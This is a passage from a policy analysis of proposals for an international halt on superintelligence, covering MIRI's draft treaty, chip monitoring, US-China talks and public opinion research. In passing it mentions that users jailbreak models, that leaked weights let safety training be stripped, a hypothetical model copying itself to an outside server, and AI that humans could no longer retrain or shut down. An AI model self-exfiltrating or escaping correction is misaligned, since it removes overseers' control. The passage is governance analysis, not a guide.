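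He prefers a smaller bargain, in which countries build data centres quickly and rent the capacity to American companies. In return, the companies would have to sell in the host country any model they sell in the United States. He would negotiate with the companies because deals with the US government can collapse over unrelated disputes, and because companies with money at stake would lobby for their hosts. But a contract with a company does not bind its government. The June 2026 order cut off access that Anthropic had already granted, and a contract would not have exempted the company.

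### What the United States could promise

Access can be part of a continuing exchange, but a guarantee of sovereignty has to hold even after one side no longer needs the exchange. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make such a guarantee believable to adversaries that might start a war to prevent it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A middle power that trades chips for a guarantee also needs a reason to believe it.

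A penalty that matters today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the leaders already there. States usually make promises credible through costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost, and only two affect what a government will want to do once it has the advantage.

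| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Can it deter a state that has gained the advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the loss exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow its rules | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The continuing cost of that work | No |
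| Reducible | Now, with repayment if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the assets are worth more than domination |

In the model, an aggressive government values domination at *V* and faces a penalty *m* for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If domination is worth 100 units and the penalty in lost reputation is 30, breaking the promise brings a net gain of 70. A sunk cost of 120 would not deter the government, because it has already lost the 120 and still gains 100 by attacking. It would therefore accept the sunk cost, appear peaceful and wait.

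The United States could also write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers say how their AI should behave. Developers train the AI to follow these documents, though it does so imperfectly. Patell and Guest think such a rule would be a useful signal even if Americans could easily remove it. The government could make removal harder by requiring a public process for changes, auditing any models without the rule and limiting who could use those models.

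The stronger version is called a foreclosure guarantee, under which American AI would always refuse to help destroy another state, whoever gave the order. Forethought's second stage depends on something very close to it. Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do what their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo much of its safety training. Other countries would also have to verify that no secret model lacked the rule, and that a compliant model would not help to build a successor without it. Even a compliant AI's honest scientific work could produce weapons for its owner.

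### Promises after a decisive advantage

Forethought argues optimistically that the United States would give up little, because it could still become as rich as it liked and conquering other countries is not an important goal of American policy. That may be true of one administration, but a guarantee has to hold under future governments too, and the American threats over Greenland in 2025 are recent enough to make even allies cautious.

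Forethought's pessimistic answer is more convincing. For the promise to bind, the United States must be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it, change the law or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. It would have to give the AI military and political power permanently. Forethought concedes that Americans might consider this insane, and compares verifying the handover to predicting who would win a civil war. It thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, with no clear point at which humans lose the ability to take back control.

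A guarantee this strong would reduce the risk of American domination, but middle powers would also have to accept a greater risk that humans lose control of AI altogether. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers think preventing accidents requires the ability to change an AI's goals, and that a lasting rule about sovereignty would probably suppress that ability. If the system turned out to have a serious flaw, its owners might be unable to correct it.

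Physical collateral avoids this problem. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The data centres that Leicht wants middle powers to build could serve this purpose if they held enough of America's computing power. But a state with a decisive advantage might replace the chips cheaply or take them by force, although it would have to act against the host and its intended victim at the same time.

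Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure countries that are certain the United States will gain such an advantage and wants to use it against them. They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that the United States would then get it, and the same chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is about 51%. If the rival would lose 100 units by being destroyed and 40 by fighting a preventive war, it should attack at any risk above 40%. A signal that reduced only the last chance to 60% would lower the combined risk to 38%, and the rival would wait.

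This reasoning helps middle powers less than it helps China. Washington has a reason to reassure a nuclear rival that might attack, but Japan or Canada can mostly threaten to stop cooperating. A modest change in American intentions might be enough to keep them supplying chips, but it would leave them with a large risk of domination. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the advantage proved temporary or never arrived. If it arrived and lasted, promises backed only by reputation or money would probably fail. Only a real transfer of control would bind the United States, and that is at least as much to ask of Washington as a halt.

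### Bargaining for access and the demand for restraint

Much of what middle powers would offer in exchange for access would speed up AI development. Chips, data centres and investment all help American companies build more powerful models, and a government that had put its pension funds into those companies would lose money if they stopped building them. Selling to China would strengthen its side of the race. Forethought lists extreme competition among the dangers of a world with several strong powers, and admits that alerting governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner. It also thinks that stronger middle powers could press both the United States and China to slow reckless development.

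Other countries would be pressing late, however. In Forethought's plan, they demand a pause when the United States is already on course for total dominance, and Forethought says their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows. It advises governments to start pushing for constraints now, but its examples are openness about the specifications of AI used by the American government and military AI that obeys international law, which would be real safety terms but would not slow anyone's AI development.

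Leicht is more willing to give up on a general pause. He thinks it is nearly impossible to get the United States to agree to one, because its strategy depends on advanced AI and China would use the time to catch up in chipmaking. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he urges safety advocates to focus on the national interests of middle powers instead of global governance. In *The Awareness Gap*, he also warns that middle powers with a weak position in an AI economy might try to slow AI progress. If he is right, successful bargaining would remove one of the main motives for restraint, because a country with a profitable place in the supply chain would have less reason to slow AI.

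The conflict is weaker for narrower demands. Leicht supports a ban on closed loops in which AI systems improve themselves, because governments could hardly monitor such loops with current methods. A country hosting American data centres could make this ban a condition of the contract and inspect the machines on its own territory. But a developer that disliked the condition could run its self-improvement research in Texas, where the host country could not inspect the machines.

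## The argument that only the United States and China can do it

The American and Chinese governments are the only ones that can send inspectors into laboratories in their own countries. Some researchers conclude that a halt has to start with an agreement between these two governments, which the rest of the world would then join. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. Amadori instead wants middle powers to form a coalition first and draw in the United States and China later.

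The argument depends mostly on how quickly other developers would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start a halt, but they would need other states to sustain it. Scher and colleagues think the two could recruit nearly all other states, given their influence.

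### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on a chip.

| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
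| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could still use existing models.

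Enforcing the limits would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring, running at full speed, could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation, so the draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and rely on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. By the draft's estimate, the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff between them, few enough to make this kind of monitoring conceivable. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers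 would be much harder to find.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Countries outside it could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

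Unlike the middle-power coalition, the United States and China could credibly threaten almost any country with force, except each other. Between the two, the agreement would depend on each believing that the other had really stopped.

### A halt without every country

A common objection is that developers would move to countries that stayed out of the coalition. MIRI answers that those countries would not have the chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, outsiders could not build a rival industry, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

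Outsiders could not get around this by renting chips through the cloud either, because members would monitor what customers did with their data centres. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or carry out the banned research anywhere in the world. An engineer who moved to a non-member country to continue the work would risk arrest.

Countries outside the coalition could still work on better algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips they needed. MIRI expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. That is plausible for the methods developers use now, but Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would fail if a new approach needed far fewer chips.

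This argument also shows that the United States and China could not do it alone. They would need the Netherlands to control the sale of chipmaking machines and Taiwan to account for the chips it makes. Including Taiwan is especially difficult because Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The stronger version of the argument is therefore that other countries' cooperation cannot produce a halt until the United States and China agree.

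### Why rivals would sign

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains how it might arise by comparing the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that American and Chinese leaders would likewise have to set aside their rivalry if they came to see superintelligence as an equally serious threat.

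The comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only alliances that formed, so it cannot show how often rivals facing a common danger failed to unite. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany until the Germans invaded in June 1941, and governments that waited for equally clear proof of the danger from superintelligence might act too late. American and Chinese leaders may also each hope to control superintelligence, whereas Churchill did not hope to take command of the German army. MIRI concedes that the threat may not look clear or external, but expects it to become clearer with time.

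### How governments could lose the option

Relying on that expectation is risky if restraint also becomes harder with time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, assumes that governments would want high assurance that their rivals were complying. Governments willing to accept more risk would need less of the monitoring he describes.

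Much of his argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments can concentrate on large data centres if they act before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, but afterwards they also have to monitor small clusters that could run it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its weights might fill only about a terabyte and the developer could not prove that it had kept no copy.

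Better algorithms would gradually undermine the limits on training as well. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model would need 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the draft's ceiling. The table shows how long the limits would keep it out of reach if research continued at a steady pace.

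| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until training fits under the 10²⁴ ceiling | Time until 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (lowest estimate) | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold (highest estimate) | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

In this example, a limit on chips alone would thus delay AI by one to five years. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Those restrictions would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, since inspectors can interview a few thousand engineers but not copies of an AI system.

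Politics could also rule out the option. Companies will lobby against restraint, and people who have come to depend on AI may oppose it too. A war between the United States and China would make negotiation almost impossible.

Barnett also worries about AI development spreading to more countries. At present an agreement could start with the United States and China, and each could then bring in its allies. If six countries had frontier AI programmes, six governments would have to give something up. Even if each were 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all six would agree would be 53%, compared with 81% for two. The leading countries would also find it harder to bring in other countries if fewer of those were closely aligned with Washington or Beijing.

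This puts Barnett at odds with many of the plans for middle powers to bargain. The shared computing centres that Brookings and the ECFR recommend would spread chips and skills, and if a middle power succeeded in building a frontier model, a halt would need the consent of one more government. Barnett would rather have states limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power through the cloud. That would keep the hardware in a few large data centres that inspectors could find, but it would also leave the renters exposed to another cut-off like the one in June 2026.

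### How much time there may be

Barnett treats AI automating its own research as one of the most dangerous steps. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when this might happen range from 2028 to 2033. If the earliest date and the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress are right, governments would have a year or two to agree on limits and start enforcing them. With the latest date and the slowest progress, there would be time for a long negotiation if it began soon.

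Arms control has often been slower than that. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If talks on AI began in earnest in late 2026 and took as long, they would end in 2035, after every date in that range. Frightened governments might move much faster, but they would still need time to locate chips and test ways of monitoring them.

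Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first to make a halt unworkable, so governments may see the point of no return only after passing it. He therefore recommends measures that governments can take now with little sacrifice, including tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor them and keeping chip production concentrated. His argument does not rely on any particular date, so it is a good reason to prepare even for a government that doubts superintelligence is near. It is a much weaker reason to halt immediately, because a government could use the same uncertainty to justify waiting until the benefits of a halt seemed to outweigh the harms.

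### What Washington and Beijing have done

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at their September meeting in Washington they agreed to set up an AI safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence". The term is misleading because Trump and his officials use it for artificial intelligence in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore need not concern systems that far exceed the best humans.

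Follow-up talks were due in November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

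Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously and that humans should always be involved in such decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi more generally on the need to keep AI under human control.

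Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to their treaty in stages, the first four of which lead to a halt. Compared with these stages, the results so far look like early steps.

| Stage | What the draft's authors envisage | What the two governments had announced by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First steps | Joint declaration on responsible AI, limits on some uses, early tracking of chips | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions, as Bessent describes it |
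| 2. Communication | Secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures, advance notice of large training runs | Channel for incident alerts, planned exchange of testing methods |
| 3. Commitments | Negotiations on training limits, trials of chip monitoring | None |
| 4. Formal agreement | Limits in force and verified | None |

None of these steps would slow the development of AI. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still train a superintelligence. Supporters can fairly reply that arms control usually starts with small steps. But Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. That position rules out the MIRI agreement for as long as he holds it.

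The two governments were also escalating their competition over chips. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks that effort is many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor two chip industries instead of one.

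Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How third countries could change the bargain

In 2023 Danny Quah, an economist in Singapore, wrote of "third nation agency", the idea that countries outside a contest between two great powers can change what those powers do to each other. If he is right, other countries could help bring about an agreement between the United States and China even if they are not strong enough to dictate its terms.

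An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for a halt. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States first, then to China.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 70, 70 | 0, 80 |
| **United States races** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

Both leaders would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 30. Now suppose other countries promise to inflict a loss of 15 on either leader if it races after its rival has halted. A leader would then get 65 for breaking a mutual halt and 70 for keeping it, so neither would break it. To make one leader stop while its rival was still racing, the other countries would have to inflict a loss of more than 30.

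Other countries may therefore need much less leverage to protect a deal than to impose one. Their prospects would then be better than the middle-power coalition's, but that depends on how much a leader values winning. If racing alone were worth 200 instead of 80, the penalty for breaking a halt would have to exceed 130. Whichever leader stopped first would also get nothing until its rival followed, and would have to trust that the penalty was large enough to make the rival do so.

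The penalty also works only if other countries can tell who broke the deal, and they cannot verify that through a private channel between Washington and Beijing. If an American developer lost control of a model and the US government privately warned China, Brazil might never learn of it. Even a private assurance that both sides had stopped training larger models would give Brazil no evidence to act on.

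The MIRI draft would give other members only slightly more than that. They could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The coalition's technical staff would pass everything they learned to those two governments, while other members would have no such guarantee. The two governments could also use their own intelligence services to make up for gaps in the inspections, and most other countries could not match those services.

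Third countries could strengthen their position by holding the leading countries' hardware as collateral, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. These third countries could then see for themselves what the machines were doing, but would learn nothing about a secret data centre elsewhere.

The draft also allows the Executive Council to admit more members, a provision intended for states with particular leverage over AI development. A seat for the Netherlands or South Korea would give at least one outside government a vote on inspections and access to the council's reports, though no guarantee of seeing everything that Washington and Beijing saw. Because the council decides by consensus, each new member could also block an inspection.

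## The argument that publics can make governments restrain AI

All these plans for a halt depend on political will that governments do not yet have, and campaigners think voters can create it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

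Campaigners disagree about how to apply the pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), have asked people to pledge to march in Washington once 100,000 have signed up. Like the activation threshold in the middle-power agreement, this condition means that no one has to act alone. The campaign group ControlAI relies less on crowds. Under its *Direct Institutional Plan* (2025), supporters brief lawmakers, officials and journalists and ask them to take a position.

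Both approaches assume a chain that runs from private worry to changes in what developers do.

| Link | What it needs | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| People worry | They hear of the danger and believe it | Doubt that superintelligence is possible or near |
| The worry becomes salient | It changes how they vote, donate or protest | More immediate problems, such as prices |
| Organisations and politicians take it up | Lasting groups, a ready proposal, votes to gain | Industry lobbying, division between parties |
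| Governments act | A majority at the right moment | Fear of a rival state, small measures that satisfy the public |
| Developers comply | Inspectors and penalties | Secrecy, relocation, fading attention |

Polls in many countries find widespread worry, so the argument depends mostly on the later links.

### Why attention fades

Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long. He described a cycle of five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. An alarming event then brings it to the attention of the public, which is confident that society can solve it. Next, people learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention even though it is still largely unsolved, and interest revives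 only occasionally.

A campaign to halt superintelligence would be most vulnerable when people learned what they would have to give up. A voter might support a ban in a poll but change her mind on hearing that it could delay new medicines or reduce the value of her pension. Downs also thought attention was most likely to fade when a problem hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and was no longer exciting. AI fits the second condition well but the others less well, because new models keep it in the news and a loss of human control would threaten everyone. But people have never experienced such a loss, and they could lose interest in the danger.

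Brief public attention can have lasting effects. Peters and Hogwood (1985) found that most of the American government's creation and reorganisation of agencies in a policy area happened when public concern peaked or just afterwards. Downs also expected institutions created during a period of alarm to outlast it. Campaigners could therefore succeed without sustaining public alarm for decades if they used a short period of it to set up an agency with the power to inspect AI developers. The agency would then have to resist pressure from the industry after most voters had stopped paying attention.

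### What a disaster can do

Many campaigners expect an accident to draw public attention to AI. Political scientists call such an accident a focusing event. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that they varied widely. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the coast of Alaska in 1989, outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland attributes the difference to the intangible effects of the nuclear accident and to the debate over nuclear power, which was already highly polarised.

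Some AI accidents would be easier to show the public than others. If an AI system shut down hospitals, television crews could film the consequences. If a model only copied itself to an outside server, there would be little to film, although experts might find that more worrying. Organised groups would also dispute what an accident meant. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after disasters. If a model copied itself, campaigners would present this as evidence about all advanced models, while the developer would blame a security mistake that it had since fixed.

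Waiting for a disaster is also dangerous when the feared outcome is irreversible. Congress was still able to pass an oil-spill law after the Exxon Valdez spill, but governments might not be able to respond after an AI disaster. The argument therefore depends on a smaller accident that frightens the public while governments are still in control, and there is no guarantee that one will happen.

### Being ready when the moment comes

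John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied health and transport policy in the 1970s, explained why alarm alone seldom changes the law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his three "streams". People must recognise a problem that policymakers could address, experts must have a workable solution, and the political mood must favour action, perhaps after an election. When the three come together, they open a policy window that may soon close.

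This supports drafting treaties before any government asks for them, as MIRI and others do, since an accident would leave little time to write one. But other people will have proposals ready too. After an accident, a legislator could choose between a treaty that needs Chinese consent and a national law on reporting incidents. The law is easier to pass and would let the government claim it had acted.

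Acting may then reduce the pressure to do more. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), proposed that people judge policy relative to what they already have. A person who finds a room too cold wants more heat until the temperature rises. In his notation, demand for more policy, *R*, is the preferred level, *P\**, minus the current level, *P*:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

Suppose voters want AI rules of strictness 80 on a scale of 100 and the current level is 20, so demand for stricter rules is the gap of 60. If a law on safety testing raises the level to 50, demand falls to 30, though developers can still build superintelligence. If voters overestimate the law and think it has raised the level to 70, demand falls to 10. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could similarly reduce demand among people who mistake it for a limit on development.

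Wlezien tested the idea on American attitudes to government spending, where people can hear that a budget has gone up. But few voters could tell whether a rule on training models was strict. The thermostat could also help campaigners, because demand should rise if a government repeals safety rules or if frightening new AI abilities raise *P\** faster than the law changes.

### How far policy follows opinion

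Some of the best evidence for the campaigners comes from Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They collected 357 cases from 1935 to 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had changed significantly, then checked whether policy had moved the same way about a year later. It had moved the same way in 43% of cases, the opposite way in 22%, and not at all in 33%, and the rest were unclear. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient.

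This result is encouraging for a movement that can lastingly change public opinion. But even a small policy change in the same direction as opinion counted as agreement, so the result is better evidence that the public can win a new testing requirement than a halt. Opinion may also have followed politicians in some cases.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), where median-income Americans appeared to have almost no separate influence on policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They then estimated the influence of each group while controlling for the others. The coefficient was 0.03 for the preferences of people with median incomes, compared with 0.76 for people at the 90th income percentile and 0.56 for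 organised interest groups.

The two income groups mostly wanted the same things, which makes it difficult to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same statistical properties and found that the method often missed real influence. When he set the true coefficient for median-income citizens at about 0.4, the method estimated it at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. In the 185 cases where the two groups were on opposite sides, median-income Americans got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time.

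Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises a related method in Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at policies where support among the rich and the poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. This combines policies the rich liked more with policies the poor liked more. The policies the rich liked more were more likely to pass and, by construction, tended to have less support among the poor. Combining the two sets can therefore hide a link between poor people's support and adoption that exists within each set (Simpson's paradox). Enns concludes that the data cannot separate the influence of the income groups, though the higher success rate of policies the rich preferred may still be an advantage for them.

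He therefore treats the public as a whole and compares it with interest groups. The table uses his published coefficients to estimate, for the most extreme cases, the chance that a proposal becomes policy within four years. Mass-based groups are organisations such as labour unions.

| Public support | Mass-based groups | Business groups most in favour | Business groups most opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
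| Highest | Most in favour | 94% | 60% |
| Highest | Most opposed | 84% | 33% |
| Lowest | Most in favour | 42% | 6% |
| Lowest | Most opposed | 19% | 2% |

These figures are correlations, and few real proposals are this extreme. They still suggest that a very popular proposal can pass against strong business opposition, and has a much better chance when organised groups back it. That supports the campaigners' emphasis on building organisations.

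American politics is biased towards the status quo, which makes it harder for the public to get the government to restrain AI. Bashir found that even when at least 80% of median-income Americans wanted a policy change, it happened within four years only 47% of the time. American law currently allows companies to try to build superintelligence, so deadlock favours the developers. Four years may also be too long to wait if the earlier forecasts of when AI research will be automated are right.

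These studies also do not measure the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The dispute over AI sets the public against some of the richest companies and individuals in the world. Enns thinks the superrich probably do have undue influence, but the studies' data cannot be used to test this.

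Public influence could matter even if it changed few decisions. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, part of an earlier exchange with Gilens, Enns (2015) examined the policies where Gilens had found a large difference between middle-income and affluent people. Enns calculated that giving middle-income people the same success rate as the affluent on those policies would have changed only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of all the proposals. That is reassuring for ordinary legislation, but a single decision about whether to allow superintelligence could matter more than all the others.

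### Why 3.5% is the wrong target

Activists often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no government withstood a campaign that drew 3.5% of the population at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The figure comes from data that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected on campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Chenoweth later identified exceptions, including Bahrain's uprising in 2011, and has cautioned against treating the figure as a law.

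Findings about how many protesters it takes to bring down a dictator do not transfer to AI. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and a huge crowd can persuade some of them to stop. An AI company can keep training a model while millions march past its offices. Protesters would have to affect it indirectly, through politicians who fear losing their seats, employees who refuse to work or local authorities that withhold permits for data centres. How many people that takes depends on who they are. In a close election, a few thousand voters in a swing district could matter more than a million people in a city that always votes for the same party.

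Halting AI development also differs from forcing out a dictator, whose resignation is a single event that the crowd can see. A halt would have to last for years, in secretive companies and in at least two countries. Most of the successful peaceful campaigns in Chenoweth's data never reached 3.5% of the population, so a smaller movement could still succeed, but exceeding that share wouldn't guarantee success.

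### Why worry may not be enough

Sceptics first argue that voters have more urgent priorities than AI. Someone who agrees with one candidate about superintelligence may still vote for the other because of rent, which is a more immediate problem. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether AI could compete with such concerns.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why an industry can defeat a much larger group. Suppose stricter AI rules were worth $10,000 to one citizen, and her joining a campaign raised their chance of passing by one in ten million. Her expected gain from joining would be a tenth of a cent. A company that stood to lose $10 billion from the rules, and could reduce their chance of passing by one percentage point, would have an expected gain of $100 million from lobbying. If the citizen believed her life was at stake,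 she would value the rules more but have no more influence over whether they passed, and they would protect her whether or not she took part. People also join movements out of duty or anger, which Olson's reasoning does not explain well, but those motives are harder to sustain than a lobbying budget.

Fear of a rival state could override public worry about AI. Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Bessent's defence of the American lead after the Shenzhen summit rests on the same fear. On this view, a president who gave in to public pressure would be endangering the public. This is the most serious objection because many voters may share it, including people who fear superintelligence but would prefer an American one to a Chinese one.

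The objection is strong against a one-sided halt but weaker against a mutual one. Voters who fear both superintelligence and China could, without contradiction, demand that their president negotiate with Beijing, which would give him a reason to offer concessions. They could also demand safety duties that would only slightly reduce American developers' lead. Public pressure therefore seems better able to produce testing rules and negotiations than to stop development outright.

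Compliance remains a problem even after a law passes. Olson's reasoning then applies with more force, because almost nobody except the companies that must fill in a reporting form cares about its details. A developer could weaken the law through exemptions or court challenges without confronting the majority that wanted it.

### Pressure without elections in China

Public opinion can matter in China even without competitive national elections. Enns notes that authoritarian regimes also take it into account, and fear of unrest gives the Communist Party a reason to do so. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. Officials were considerably more likely to respond when the message threatened collective action or a complaint to higher authorities. The national government also dropped most of its Covid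 restrictions in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities, though the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering.

These cases involved hardships that people felt every day. If AI put many Chinese workers out of work, officials would have reason to worry about unrest, but they could respond with subsidies or limits on automation without restricting frontier research. Worry about superintelligence would be harder to express. A 2013 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to act together. This blocks the step at which organisations would normally take up an issue.

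The last step of the argument, in which governments restrain AI companies, could be stronger in China than in the United States. If China's leadership ordered a company to stop training a model, the company would have little chance of delaying the order through courts or elections. But the leadership could reverse the order just as easily, and no voters could punish it. American campaigners would therefore struggle to convince voters that China's restraint would last.

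## Whether supply chains and markets give other countries enough leverage

Voters outside the United States and China can affect the race to superintelligence only if their governments have something those two countries need. Those governments can offer or withhold the machines, chips and materials that go into AI hardware, and access to the customers who pay for AI products.

### Who can use a chokepoint

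The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why some states can turn economic networks against others. Money, data and components tend to pass through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can shut others out, or watch what passes through to learn what they are doing. To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use that authority. In 2012, for example, the European Union used its authority over SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to make it disconnect Iranian banks.

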